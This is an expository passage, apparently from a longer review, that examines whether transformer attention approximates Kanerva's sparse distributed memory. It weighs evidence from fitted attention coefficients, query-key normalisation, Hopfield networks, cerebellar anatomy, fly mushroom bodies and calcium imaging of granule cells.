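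Applying the fitting procedure to the exact overlaps gives β values of about 9, 14 and 28, respectively. The paper reports 35.5 for the last value.

The cleanest test used translation models with query-key normalisation (Henry et al., 2020), which scales queries and keys to unit length and learns β during training. Across five translation tasks, the attention heads learned β values between about 10 and 25. These fall between the reference values, closer to the noise-tolerant end, as expected of a system that deals with imperfect cues.

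In the Stanford lecture, Bricken called this weak evidence, because the reference radii assume random patterns, which real data are not. The range is also wide, and any mechanism that picks one item out of a thousand by exponential weighting needs coefficients of similar size, whether or not it resembles SDM. For a query to give half of its attention to one key among 1,024, with the others pointing in random directions in 64 dimensions, β must be about 7 if the query matches that key perfectly and about 20 if their cosine is only 0.5.

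The test on GPT-2 is less direct, because that model fixes its coefficient and lets the lengths of its vectors vary. Bricken and Pehlevan fed eight texts to the versions with 117 million and 774 million parameters and treated the largest softmax input in each head as an effective β. Nearly all the values lay between 3 and 12, with a few as high as 71. These are lower bounds, since a text may never produce a perfect match for a given head, but many are still below 9, the value for the largest reference radius. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that attention in practice chooses among fewer than 1,024 distinct patterns, which would make a larger radius optimal.

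The effective coefficient also changes with depth, so a single radius cannot describe the whole model. It starts high, dips, spikes in the middle layers and falls again towards the end, which means the middle layers attend to very few tokens and the last layers to more. Ramsauer and colleagues found a similar profile in BERT, another transformer, except in its first layer.

### Did the memory model predict query-key normalisation?

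SDM offers a reason why query-key normalisation might help, since the derivation requires unit vectors and a suitable β. Bricken and Pehlevan write that SDM "predicted" the method, but Henry and colleagues had published it a year earlier, and Bricken and Pehlevan's appendix says that the idea had already been tested.

Query-key normalisation has since become common. Raschka's *QK-Norm* lists OLMo 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3, MiniMax, GLM-4.5 and Sarvam 30B among the models that use it. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared the reference code of Qwen3 with that of Llama, the most widely copied open design, and found that this normalisation was the main difference. However, Raschka reports that Cohere dropped it from its Tiny Aya model because it could interfere with handling long texts.

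Developers adopted query and key normalisation to keep training stable, a purpose unrelated to memory. Without it, queries and keys can grow during training until the softmax saturates and learning becomes unstable. The Qwen3 report, which Türkoğlu quotes, gives this reason for using it.

The modern version also differs from the one Bricken and Pehlevan studied. It divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain (*QK-Normed MLA*, 2026), so one cannot simply read off a single β. The implementation in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) has no learned temperature. Before training changes the gains, this scaling gives a β equal to the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 8 for 64 dimensions and about 11 for 128. The initial β is therefore close to that of the noise-tolerant SDM because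 of an engineering convention, which makes agreement with the reference radii even less informative.

If transformers work well because they approximate SDM, bringing them closer to it should improve them. The evidence for that is mixed. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, normalising queries and keys to unit length lowered the validation loss of a model with 190 million parameters from 4.19 to 4.10. At 7 billion parameters it made almost no difference, with a loss of 2.89 for the standard model and 2.90 for the normalised one.

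Bricken and Pehlevan tried a similar change on the values, training one GPT-2 model that scaled its value vectors to unit length and one that did not. The two performed almost identically. In the lecture, Bricken said that the link to SDM had not so far improved transformer designs.

### How many neurons the match needs

A transformer computes its weights as decimal numbers, but SDM's weights come from counting neurons, so it can represent a very small overlap only if it has enough neurons for some to fall inside. Bricken and Pehlevan's reference radii assume one neuron at every possible address, which for 64 bits means 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. They acknowledge that this is biologically implausible. The next table shows how far the number could fall, calculated from the sizes of the spheres.

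| Radius | Share of neurons active | Neurons needed for one active on average | For 1,000 active | For one shared with the target when 8 of 64 bits are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.2 trillion | 2.2 quadrillion | 4.5 quadrillion |
| 11 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 million | 20 billion | 800 million |
| 15 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 82,000 | 82 million | 960,000 |

The paper prints 1.22 × 10⁻⁸ for the share at radius 15, which appears to be a misprint for 1.22 × 10⁻⁵.

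One active neuron is the bare minimum, but it cannot represent the difference between a weight of 0.3 and one of 0.03, and a cue with a few errors would often activate no neuron that stores the right word. Kanerva's standard case has about 1,000 active locations. The human brain has about 90 billion neurons, roughly 70 billion of them in the cerebellum. With 1,000 active neurons, a memory with radius 15 would fit easily, one with radius 11 would need more than a quarter of the cerebellum to imitate a single attention head, and one with radius 5 would need more neurons than any brain has.

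Bricken and Pehlevan could simulate only 100,000 individual neurons in 64 dimensions. Of the six radii they tried, the memory could correct errors only at 19 bits. That radius corresponds to a β below 9, which gives flatter attention than any head in the translation models. A memory of realistic size can therefore perform something like attention, but in 64 dimensions it has difficulty matching the sharpest heads.

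### Whether sparse activity does the work

In SDM, attention becomes sharper as activity becomes sparser. Shrinking the radius from 15 to 5 triples β and reduces the share of active neurons by a factor of about 27 million. This is the strongest connection between attention and sparse activity in Bricken's sense. Neurons in SDM could also produce softmax-like weights without computing exponentials, since each one only has to activate when the cue is near enough. However, other constructions produce the same weights with units that are not sparse.

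One of them uses random features. Give each hidden unit a vector *w* of random, normally distributed numbers, and let its response to an input *x* be

$$\phi_w(x) = e^{\,w\cdot x - \|x\|^2/2}$$

The product of a unit's responses to two inputs *x* and *y*, averaged over all possible *w*, is exactly e^(*x*·*y*). To store a key and its value, each unit multiplies the value by its response to the key and adds the result to its store. To read, each unit multiplies its store by its response to the query, and the network adds up the results and divides by the total weight. Choromanski and colleagues used features of this kind to build the Performer, a faster approximation of the transformer, in *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020).

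This is SDM with a different activation rule. The fixed random units and additive storage are the same, but every unit responds to every input, so approximating attention doesn't require sparse activity.

Sparsity may still save units. If *x* and *y* are the same unit vector scaled so that their dot product is β, the squared relative error of one unit's estimate is about e^(4β). At β = 1, about 55 units reduce the error to the size of the quantity being estimated. At β = 14.4, that would take about 10²⁵ units, compared with 20 million for an SDM with radius 11. Better ways of choosing the random vectors require fewer units, so this gap applies only to the plainest version. At such a high β, a few units with enormous responses dominate the sum, so the code is effectively sparse.

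Hopfield networks lead to attention by a route that needs no layer of random units at all. The original network stores patterns as low points of an energy function and moves downhill from the cue. In *Dense associative memory for pattern recognition* (2016), Krotov and Hopfield used a steeper energy function, which separates similar patterns better and lets the network store many more of them. Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield networks is all you need*, applied the idea to continuous vectors. With stored patterns *x* and current state ξ, their energy is, up to a constant,

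$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot\xi} + \frac{1}{2}\|\xi\|^2$$

The slope of the first term is minus the softmax-weighted average of the stored patterns, and the slope of the second is ξ itself. Setting the total to zero gives the update rule, which replaces ξ with that weighted average. This update is exactly attention, and it doesn't need a fitted coefficient or unit-length vectors. Learned projections then turn the stored patterns into separate keys and values.

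The Hopfield derivation is mathematically stronger than the SDM derivation because it is exact and comes with convergence proofs. Bricken and Pehlevan reply that SDM is more biologically plausible, since its parts correspond to known cell types. They also show that the original Hopfield network is a special case of SDM. This requires each pattern to have its own neuron and write only to that one, and every neuron to respond to every cue. Those changes remove distributed storage and sparse activity, so the features that SDM shares with attention can't depend on either.

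In *Universal Hopfield Networks*, Millidge and colleagues (2022) describe these memories as the same three operations: comparing the cue with the stored items, exaggerating the differences between the resulting scores, and combining the stored contents. SDM and attention differ mainly in the second operation. Both give stored items weights that fall steeply with distance from the cue, and sparse units are one way to produce such weights.

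### Weights that reach zero

Softmax gives every item a nonzero weight. In 2016, Martins and Astudillo proposed an alternative, sparsemax, that can give items a weight of zero. It subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to 1. For scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, sparsemax gives weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, whereas softmax at β = 1 gives the last item about 0.21. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (Hu et al., 2023) applies this kind of sparsity to Hopfield networks.

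*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) relates such rules to kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging nearby examples. A compact kernel gives no weight to examples beyond a certain distance. SDM's binary overlap is compact because it is zero beyond twice the radius. In this respect, SDM is more like the sparse variants than the softmax attention that most transformers use.

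Ordinary softmax can still concentrate attention on a few tokens, but those tokens need not be good matches for the query. Language models often put a large share of their attention on the first token of a text regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink. Tao and colleagues observed it in their 7-billion-parameter models. They also hid relevant sentences among distractors and measured how strongly the final query favoured the relevant ones. The normalised model, which is closer to SDM, scored 0.24 on their signal-to-noise measure, compared with 0.27 for the standard model.

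Attention weights can also mislead about what a layer retrieves. Bricken and Pehlevan found that tokens in GPT-2 that receive little attention often have very long value vectors. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a token with a weight of 1 and a value vector of length 1. A head with concentrated weights may therefore output a mixture of several tokens' values, so the number of heavily weighted tokens is a poor measure of the sparsity of its output.

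### A rival reading in the hippocampus

The SDM account links attention to the cerebellum, while others link it to the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories of events. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that the brain may use separate representations to find a memory (keys) and to hold its content (values). Keys could then be easy to tell apart while values preserve detail. They suggest that the hippocampus holds the keys and the neocortex holds the values.

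A second talk in Stanford CS25 described a model of the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that came to resemble a transformer, although its designers had not intended this. They based the model on place cells, which fire at one location in a room, and grid cells, which fire at many locations arranged in a hexagonal pattern. The model learns the general layout of space separately from what it observes at each place, so in a new environment it only has to attach new observations to positions in a map it has already learned. When it returns to a position, it retrieves the observation attached to it, with the position acting as the key and the observation as the value.

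Both readings can be right, since two brain regions might use the same operation. But if the same equation fits circuits wired so differently, the equation's resemblance to attention cannot show which circuit performs the operation. Sparse keys would help the hippocampal memory because they overlap less, but its retrieval rule works with any keys that are far enough apart.

### Feed-forward layers as long-term memory

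Attention can only retrieve what is in the current text. Bricken and Pehlevan propose that the transformer's feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of its parameters, work as a second memory that persists across texts. In this view, each hidden unit's input weights act as a key, and the vector it adds to the output acts as a value.

The main evidence comes from two earlier studies. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers with extra keys and values that were learned directly in training and always available to attention. The model performed about as well as the original. Geva and colleagues examined the feed-forward layers of a trained transformer and concluded that they act as key-value memories.

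A feed-forward layer matches SDM better than attention does in some ways. It has a fixed set of units, and each one holds a blend of many things the network has learned, as a hard location does. Bricken said in the lecture that it was "almost more natural" to interpret SDM as a network of this kind, with a rule that keeps only the most excited units active. The pattern perspective gives precise distances but requires the network to keep every item, which limits the length of text it can handle. The neuron perspective removes that limit but adds noise.

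The match also has gaps. An ordinary feed-forward layer does not limit how many of its units respond, and it learns its weights gradually over many updates, whereas SDM keeps its addresses fixed and stores a word in a single write. SDM also does not explain why transformers stack their layers. It can store addresses and words only once they are known, but every layer above the first has to learn what its keys and values should be.

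## How the cerebellum matches the memory model, and how sparse its activity is

Bricken and Pehlevan connect attention to the brain through sparse distributed memory (SDM), so the connection holds only if some part of the brain works like SDM. Kanerva and Bricken both propose the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to produce smooth, well-timed movements. If they are right, each part of SDM should correspond to a type of cell or fibre in the cerebellum, and only a few granule cells, the counterparts of SDM's hard locations, should be active at once. Anatomists had worked out most of the wiring by the late 1960s, but recordings from large groups of granule cells in behaving animals came only around 2017. Those recordings did not show the sparse activity that the theory had led people to expect.

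### The path of a signal through the cerebellum

Mossy fibres carry information from the senses and about the body's position and activity elsewhere in the brain. They excite granule cells, each of which has about four short dendrites. A granule cell's axon rises towards the surface of the cerebellum and splits to form a long parallel fibre, which runs through the flat dendritic trees of a few hundred Purkinje cells and contacts about half of them. Purkinje cells sum these signals. Their axons are the only output of the cerebellar cortex, the cerebellum's folded outer layer, and inhibit the deeper nuclei that pass its results to the rest of the brain.

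Golgi cells and climbing fibres also regulate this path. Golgi cells receive excitation from mossy and parallel fibres and inhibit the granule cells, so inhibition increases when activity rises. Climbing fibres come from the inferior olive, a small structure in the brainstem, and drive learning. Each Purkinje cell receives a single climbing fibre, whose signal changes the strength of the parallel-fibre synapses that have just been active.

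Brunel, Hakim and Nadal (2025), in *From the perceptron to the cerebellum*, give these approximate numbers for humans:

| Part | Number |
|---|---|
| Mossy fibres | 250 million |
| Granule cells | 50 billion |
| Purkinje cells | 15 million |
| Inferior olive cells | 1 million |

There are about 200 granule cells for every mossy fibre, and each Purkinje cell receives roughly 150,000 parallel fibres. Other estimates put the number of granule cells at 60 or 70 billion, so their reported share of the brain's neurons is half in some papers and about 80% in others.

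Researchers often study this circuit through eyeblink conditioning. They show an animal a light and puff air at its eye a fraction of a second later. After many repetitions the animal closes its eye before the puff arrives. Blocking the cerebellum's output prevents the early blink. Early in training the puff triggers strong climbing-fibre responses in the Purkinje cells, and these responses disappear as the animal learns.

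### The theories of Marr and Albus

David Marr (1969) and James Albus (1971) independently proposed that granule cells make similar inputs easier to tell apart. Marr's reasoning is simple enough to follow in full. Suppose each input pattern activates *L* mossy fibres, and two patterns have *W* of them in common. Their cosine similarity is then *W*/*L*. Now give every possible group of *n* mossy fibres its own granule cell, which fires only if all *n* are active. The similarity of the two granule-cell patterns is

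$$\binom{W}{n}\bigg/\binom{L}{n} \approx \left(\frac{W}{L}\right)^n$$

If two patterns share 80 of their 100 active mossy fibres, recoding them into groups of three reduces their similarity from 0.8 to 0.51. If they share 50, it drops from 0.5 to 0.12. The recoding also makes activity sparser. When a tenth of the mossy fibres are active, only about one group of three in a thousand is fully active.

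Marr estimated that granule cells have about four inputs and need about three of them active to fire. He proposed that Golgi cells adjust this threshold to keep activity low. The next table shows how much this adjustment matters by giving the share of granule cells that would fire if each had four independent inputs.

| Mossy fibres active | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
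|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 5.2% | 0.37% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 76% | 35% | 8.4% | 0.81% |
| 45% | 91% | 61% | 24% | 4.1% |

The same wiring can produce very sparse or very dense activity, so nobody can infer sparseness from anatomy alone.

Both theorists treated the Purkinje cell as a perceptron, a unit that fires when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The number of patterns a perceptron can learn to classify is proportional to its number of independent inputs. Marr estimated that one Purkinje cell samples about 7,000 mossy fibres. Because their signals reach it through 150,000 granule cells, it could learn about 20 times as many patterns as it could from the mossy fibres directly, if the granule cells' responses are sufficiently independent.

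Marr and Albus disagreed about how the cerebellum learns. Marr thought that climbing fibres strengthen the active synapses. Albus argued that this strengthening could continue unchecked, and proposed that climbing fibres signal errors and weaken the synapses that contributed to them. In 1982 Masao Ito's group observed this weakening in laboratory preparations, and many others have since confirmed it.

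### Matching the circuit to the memory

Kanerva developed SDM without reference to brain anatomy and noticed the resemblance afterwards. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, set out the correspondence in detail:

| Sparse distributed memory | Cerebellum |
|---|---|
| Cue, or address of a stored word | Activity of the mossy fibres |
| Hard location | Granule cell |
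| Fixed address of a location | The mossy fibres that its dendrites contact |
| Counters of a location | Synapses of its parallel fibre with Purkinje cells |
| Word to be written | Activity of the climbing fibres |
| Sum and threshold for one output bit | Purkinje cell |
| Control over how many locations respond | Golgi cells |

The hardest requirement for a biological version of SDM is that each bit of a new word must reach the right counter in every active location and no other counters. Bricken and colleagues find it striking that the cerebellum meets this requirement. Each climbing fibre contacts its own Purkinje cell and can change that cell's synapses with the active parallel fibres.

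The cerebellum's anatomy matches SDM, but this does not favour SDM over older theories, because Marr and Albus built their models from the same anatomy and assigned nearly the same roles to the same cells. SDM adds a calculation of how much each stored word contributes to a read, and this calculation is the part that resembles attention. It changes when each location has only a few inputs.

By Marr's formula, a stored pattern with cosine similarity *c* to the cue would receive a weight proportional to *cⁿ*, where *n* is the number of inputs a granule cell needs. Near a perfect match, *cⁿ* falls at the same rate as *e*^(*nc*), so *n* corresponds to the softmax coefficient β. Three or four inputs give a β of 3 or 4, while the attention heads in the translation models learned values between 10 and 25. The power law helps suppress distant patterns because it falls faster than this exponential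 at low similarity. With a tenth of the mossy fibres active, an unrelated pattern has a similarity of about 0.1 and gets a thousandth of the target's weight when *n* is 3. Even so, a thousand unrelated patterns would together receive as much weight as the target. A cerebellum built to Marr's specifications would perform a similarity-weighted read, but a much less selective one than a typical attention head.

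The correspondence also leaves out the deep nuclei and several cell types, including the basket cells that inhibit Purkinje cells. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, caution that the cerebellum's regions may not all perform the same computation. The wiring looks much the same everywhere, but the regions receive different signals and serve functions from eye movements to thinking.

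### Few inputs, and not quite random ones

In Kanerva's original design, every hard location checks the whole address, whereas a granule cell samples only about four mossy fibres. Jaeckel's hyperplane design shows that a memory can work when each location checks only a few inputs. *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* (Litwin-Kumar and colleagues, 2017) explains why so few inputs may even be best. According to Brunel and colleagues, that study found that four or five inputs are enough to give each granule cell a unique combination and bring the variety of granule-cell responses close to its maximum.

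Giving each granule cell more than four inputs would add little. If a cell can reach 50 mossy fibres, there are 230,300 possible sets of four inputs but only 1,225 sets of two. Two cells with four random inputs each share 8% of them on average. With 25 inputs each, they would share half and respond much more alike. Short dendrites with few contacts therefore save wiring and keep the cells' responses distinct.

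SDM also assumes random addresses, but the cerebellum's connections are not entirely random. In *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (2023), Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues reconstructed part of a mouse cerebellum from electron microscope images and found more redundancy than random wiring would produce. In their simulations, this redundancy made the circuit more resistant to noise and reduced its capacity very little.

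Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, found instead that granule cells in their reconstruction shared fewer mossy fibres than chance would predict. Their simulations of chance allowed each cell to connect only to fibres within its reach, so some of the disagreement may come from how each group defined random. Neither result rules out the comparison with SDM, since Keeler had already shown that SDM works better on real data when its addresses follow the data. But capacity figures that assume random addresses no longer apply directly.

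The signs of the connections also need adjusting, because a location in the original SDM requires some inputs that count against a match, but mossy fibres only excite granule cells. Bricken and colleagues solve this by using addresses with no negative entries, which again brings the model closer to Jaeckel's hyperplane design.

### Learning from errors

SDM's write operation adds the new word to the active counters, whatever they already contain. The cerebellum seems to learn differently. Kawato and colleagues describe the standard account in three steps. A Purkinje cell's output is a weighted sum of its parallel-fibre inputs, *y* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*. Because the cell is inhibitory, learning should bring −*y* close to some target *ŷ*, which makes the error *ŷ* + *y*. Changing each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest gives

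$$\Delta w_i = -2\varepsilon\,(\hat{y}+y)\,x_i$$

where ε sets the speed of learning. If the climbing fibre fires above its usual rate when the error is positive and below it when the error is negative, the synapses can follow this rule. They would weaken when parallel and climbing fibres are active together, and strengthen when a parallel fibre is active alone. Experiments have found both effects. The weak point is that climbing fibres normally fire only about once a second, which leaves little room to signal a negative error by firing less. Brunel and colleagues also note that climbing fibres can carry information about rewards and behaviour, so "error" may be too narrow a description.

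Bricken and colleagues accept that learning from an error signal is closer to the biology than SDM's plain addition. They argue that the two rules are compatible because both can produce the same stored values. However, the difference weakens the case for sparse activity, because sparsity matters most when a memory writes each word only once. If Purkinje cells learn from errors over many repetitions, they could tolerate much denser activity among the granule cells, as Hassoun's memory does among its locations.

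Measurements of Purkinje-cell synapses don't settle which rule applies. Anatomy suggests that a parallel fibre contacts about half of the Purkinje cells in its path, but Isope and Barbour detected a response in only about 10% of the pairs they tested in rats. About 80% of the synapses therefore appear to be silent. Brunel and colleagues calculated that a perceptron with no negative weights should have 50% silent synapses when it stores as much as it can, and more if it must resist noise. This model matches the recordings well when its parameters are fitted to them. But SDM would also have many silent synapses if its counters could not go below zero. In Kanerva's standard case with 10,000 stored words, about 56% of the counters are zero or negative.

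### Learning when to respond

An animal in an eyeblink experiment learns both whether and when to blink. If the puff comes a quarter of a second after the light, the eyelid closes at about that time. Bricken and Pehlevan concede that SDM does not explain how Purkinje cells store such intervals. *Neural circuits encode prior knowledge of temporal statistics* (2026) reports, from electrode recordings in the cerebellum of 31 mice, that Purkinje-cell activity reflects the range of intervals the animals have experienced and resembles the eyelid movement that anticipates the puff.

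One reply keeps SDM's basic operation and encodes the timing in the address. If different granule cells respond at different delays after the light, the set of active cells at 250 milliseconds differs from the set at 100. Learning can then change only the synapses active at the right moment. The cerebellum has several possible sources of such delays, including unipolar brush cells, which pass on mossy-fibre signals with widely varying time courses. SDM can handle these changing addresses in principle, but the theory doesn't explain where they come from.

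The cerebellum's write operation also has to allow for delay, because error signals arrive after the movement that caused the error. According to Kawato and colleagues, a parallel-fibre synapse changes most when the climbing fibre fires about 100 milliseconds after the parallel fibre, and the best delay appears to vary between regions. In SDM, by contrast, the address and the word arrive together.

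### The mushroom body of the fly

Insects have a smaller circuit with a similar layout. In the mushroom body of the fruit fly, about 2,000 Kenyon cells receive smell information through roughly 50 types of input channel, and each cell samples about six or seven inputs. Bricken and Pehlevan match Kenyon cells to granule cells, mushroom body output neurons to Purkinje cells, and dopamine neurons to climbing fibres. Bricken and colleagues point out that the FlyModel, an artificial network based on this circuit, implements the hyperplane version of SDM, although its designers did not intend it to.

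Kenyon cells are sparsely active. In *Olfactory Representations by Drosophila Mushroom Body Neurons* (2008), Turner, Bazhenov and Laurent recorded electrically from individual cells. The neurons that supply the mushroom body responded to more than half of the odours, while Kenyon cells responded to only about 6%. Those figures measure lifetime sparsity. Honegger, Campbell and Turner (2011) then imaged more than 100 Kenyon cells at a time and found that the population response was also sparse, even for complex mixtures.

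Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, interpret this circuit as a form of hashing. A hash is a short tag that a computer uses to find an item quickly. Locality-sensitive hashing gives similar items similar tags, so a search can find near matches without comparing everything. The fly's version has three steps:

1. The circuit evens out the overall strength of the input, so that the tag depends on the smell and not its concentration.
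2. Each Kenyon cell adds up a small random selection of the inputs.
3. An inhibitory neuron silences all but the most excited 5% or so of the Kenyon cells, and those that remain form the tag.

Two unrelated odours that each activate 100 of 2,000 cells share about five of those cells by chance. Conventional hashing methods usually compress the input, while the fly expands it and then keeps only the strongest responses. When Dasgupta and colleagues applied the fly's method to standard collections of images and word vectors, it found nearest neighbours more accurately than a conventional hash of the same length.

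Lin and colleagues (2014) tested whether sparse activity matters to the fly by blocking the large neuron that inhibits the Kenyon cells. More cells then responded to each odour, and the patterns for different odours overlapped more. The flies could no longer learn to distinguish similar odours, although they could still distinguish very different ones. This is stronger evidence than the anatomical match, because the researchers changed the activity's density and saw the predicted loss. The mushroom body is therefore the best biological case for an SDM-like memory with sparse activity, at least for recognising smells.

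### Recordings from granule cells

Kanerva and Bricken expected the same sparse activity in the cerebellum, but in 2023 Bricken and colleagues still listed it among the predictions that needed more evidence. Granule cells are tiny and tightly packed, which makes it hard to record many of them with electrodes, so researchers have turned to calcium imaging. They load cells with an indicator that glows more brightly when calcium rises, as it does when a cell fires, and watch the cells through a microscope.

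Giovannucci, Badura and colleagues imaged granule cells in six mice during eyeblink conditioning (*Cerebellar granule cells acquire a widespread predictive feedback signal during motor learning*, 2017). By the end of training, 64% of the cells they monitored carried a signal related to the learned blink. Their software detected only about 31% of the granule cells in view, but even if none of the undetected cells responded, about 20% of all the granule cells in view would have carried the signal. Marr had expected fewer than 5% of granule cells to be active in any 50-millisecond period, and Albus had suggested 1% or less.

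The granule cells also carried overlapping information about the size of the blink. Giovannucci and colleagues added up the information from each cell and divided the total by the information from the whole group. This ratio would be 1 if every cell contributed something new, but its median was 12. Marr's recoding should make granule cells less alike, so this redundancy is as hard to reconcile with the theory as the number of active cells.

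Wagner, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Cerebellar granule cells encode the expectation of reward*, trained mice to push a handle for sugar water that came after a delay. The activity of 85% of 561 granule cells changed during the task. Few cells may still have been active at any one moment, because they reached their peaks at different times throughout the task and some became less active during the movement. Many were also quite selective, with about 9% responding while the mouse waited for a reward, 12% when an expected reward failed to arrive, and 5.5% when the reward came.

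Two studies of young zebrafish also found broad activity. Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, showed moving stripes to six fish, whose eyes followed them. Of 543 granule cells, 187, or about a third, had responses that fitted a simple model of the stripes' movement. Knogler and colleagues described granule-cell activity in zebrafish as dense. But the zebrafish is a weak test of a theory about enormous numbers of cells, because it has so few. Sylvester and colleagues counted about 700 granule cells in the main layer on each side, for 50 to 100 Purkinje cells. Humans have over 3,000 granule cells for each Purkinje cell.

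### How much the slow indicators explain

Calcium rises quickly when a cell fires but takes much longer to clear. In Sylvester and colleagues' experiments, the signal took about 1.7 seconds to fall to 37% of its peak. If each cell fired one 24-millisecond burst every five seconds, with different cells firing at different times, about 0.5% of the cells would be firing at any moment, but nearly a quarter would still glow at more than half their peak brightness. Analysts can correct for this blurring if they know how fast the signal decays, but noise limits how accurately they can do so.

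How sparse activity looks also depends on the time each image covers. Kawato and colleagues consider a microscope that takes 30 images a second, so each image covers about 33 milliseconds. If half the cells are active in the same image and each fires only once, about 1.5% of all cells fire in any given millisecond. On this view, activity that looks dense could be sparse on the time scale that matters for precise movements.

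That figure is a lower limit because it assumes one spike per cell. *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission* describes an awake rabbit's granule cell that was silent at rest but fired bursts when the animal was rotated. Each burst had about 12 spikes, at about 530 spikes per second. If half the cells fired one such burst per image, about 18% would fire in any millisecond.

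One millisecond is also probably the wrong interval for judging a theory of learning, because a parallel-fibre synapse remains eligible for change for about 100 milliseconds, and all the cells that fire in that time can interfere with one another's stored patterns. Marr used 50 milliseconds. When Giovannucci and colleagues trained mice with a light, the puff began 250 milliseconds after the light came on, so activity before the puff could spread over five of Marr's intervals. If each responding cell was active in only one interval, about 13% of the monitored cells were active in each. Counting the undetected cells as silent reduces this to about 4%, just below Marr's limit. The data therefore do not strictly rule out Marr's prediction, but they make it unlikely, because it would require the cells to take turns almost perfectly and all the undetected ones to stay silent.

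Electrical recordings avoid the problem of slow calcium signals but cover few cells. *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* (2015) reported the first recordings from inside granule cells in awake mice, and found very low firing rates at rest. It also explained that calcium imaging can make activity look sparser than it is, because the indicators may miss single spikes, or denser, because they may pick up calcium that enters at synapses without making the cell fire.

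Better indicators may narrow the range. *High-frequency spike inference with particle Gibbs sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the timing of individual spikes from fluorescence and tests it on granule cells in brain slices, using a newer indicator, GCaMP8f. Researchers would still have to apply such methods to large populations in behaving animals.

### Varied activity and the role of inhibition

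Later experiments have restored part of the classical picture. Lanore and colleagues (2021), in *Cerebellar granule cell axons support high-dimensional representations*, imaged parallel fibres in mice that were free to run or move their whiskers. Brunel and colleagues report that Lanore's team found sparse activity with many dimensions, about one for every five fibres. The number of dimensions is the number of independent patterns of variation in a population's activity, so if all the cells rise and fall together, there is only one. Lanore and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found few dimensions because they trained animals to repeat one simple action, which left little variation in behaviour for the cells' activity to reflect.

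Their explanation is plausible for the redundancy that Giovannucci and colleagues found, since a population that responds mainly to one blink can show little other activity. It accounts less well for density, because the number of dimensions in a population's activity is separate from its sparsity. Activity can be dense and have many dimensions, if half the cells fire in ever-changing combinations, or be sparse and have only one, if the same few cells always fire together. For a Purkinje cell that learns from errors, the number of dimensions may matter more than the number of active cells, because it determines how many different responses the cell can learn.

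Fleming and colleagues (2024) tested the role of inhibition directly in *Local synaptic inhibition mediates cerebellar granule cell pattern separation and enables learned sensorimotor associations*. They used a drug to block inhibition only at granule cells in awake mice. More cells then responded to a stimulus, and the responses to different stimuli overlapped more. The mice also performed worse on a movement task that depends on the cerebellum. Many granule cells normally receive enough excitation to fire, but inhibition stops them.

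This is the cerebellar counterpart of the experiment on flies, and the best support for the role that Marr gave to Golgi cells. It shows that inhibition makes activity sparser and that the animal benefits, but not that activity is as sparse as Marr or Albus predicted. Bricken and colleagues model this inhibition as a rule that keeps exactly *k* cells active, and they consider the rule's fit to real Golgi cells one of the weakest parts of their biological case.

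Simulations also suggest that inhibition plays a large role. *A computational model of the cerebellar granular layer calibrated to experimental data* (2025) represents a tone by activating 45% of the mossy fibres, and finds that inhibition improves the representation of combined stimuli. According to the earlier table, at that level of input the share of granule cells firing would stay below 5% only if each cell needed all four of its inputs to be active.

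The most recent imaging still finds widespread and lasting activity. Filio, Otchere and colleagues trained mice to push a handle for a delayed release of dopamine directly in the brain, a reward that requires no eating or drinking movements. Many granule cells remained active while the mice waited and stopped when the dopamine arrived. Cells that stay active throughout the delay cannot be firing in turn, so the slow decay of calcium signals is a less convincing explanation for the widespread activity in this experiment.

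Sparseness may also vary with the region and the task. Kawato and colleagues expect Marr's theory to apply best to the newer, outer parts of the cerebellum, which they estimate have about four times as many granule cells per mossy fibre as the middle. They also point out that much of the evidence against the theory came from older regions, often in anaesthetised animals. But the 2017 imaging studies used awake animals, so this argument does not apply to them.

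### When a denser code is better

Perhaps the assumption that granule cells should always be sparsely active was wrong. Marr and Albus thought the cerebellum recognised patterns, each requiring its own response, whereas Ito thought it controlled movements, where a slightly different input usually calls for a slightly different output. In *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023) calculated how active the granule cells should be in each case.

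Their model has a layer of inputs, a much larger layer of granule cells with random connections, and an output that learns a weighted sum. Raising the granule cells' threshold makes their activity sparser. Depending on the kind of task, the output has to either sort random patterns into arbitrary categories or learn a smooth function from examples and apply it to new inputs.

How well the output generalises from one input to another depends on how many active granule cells the two inputs share. The following table shows this overlap for inputs of different similarity, calculated for simple on-off cells with random connections.

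| Share of granule cells active | Very similar inputs (correlation 0.9) | Moderately similar (0.5) | Unrelated (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 32% | 10% |
| 1% | 54% | 13% | 1% |

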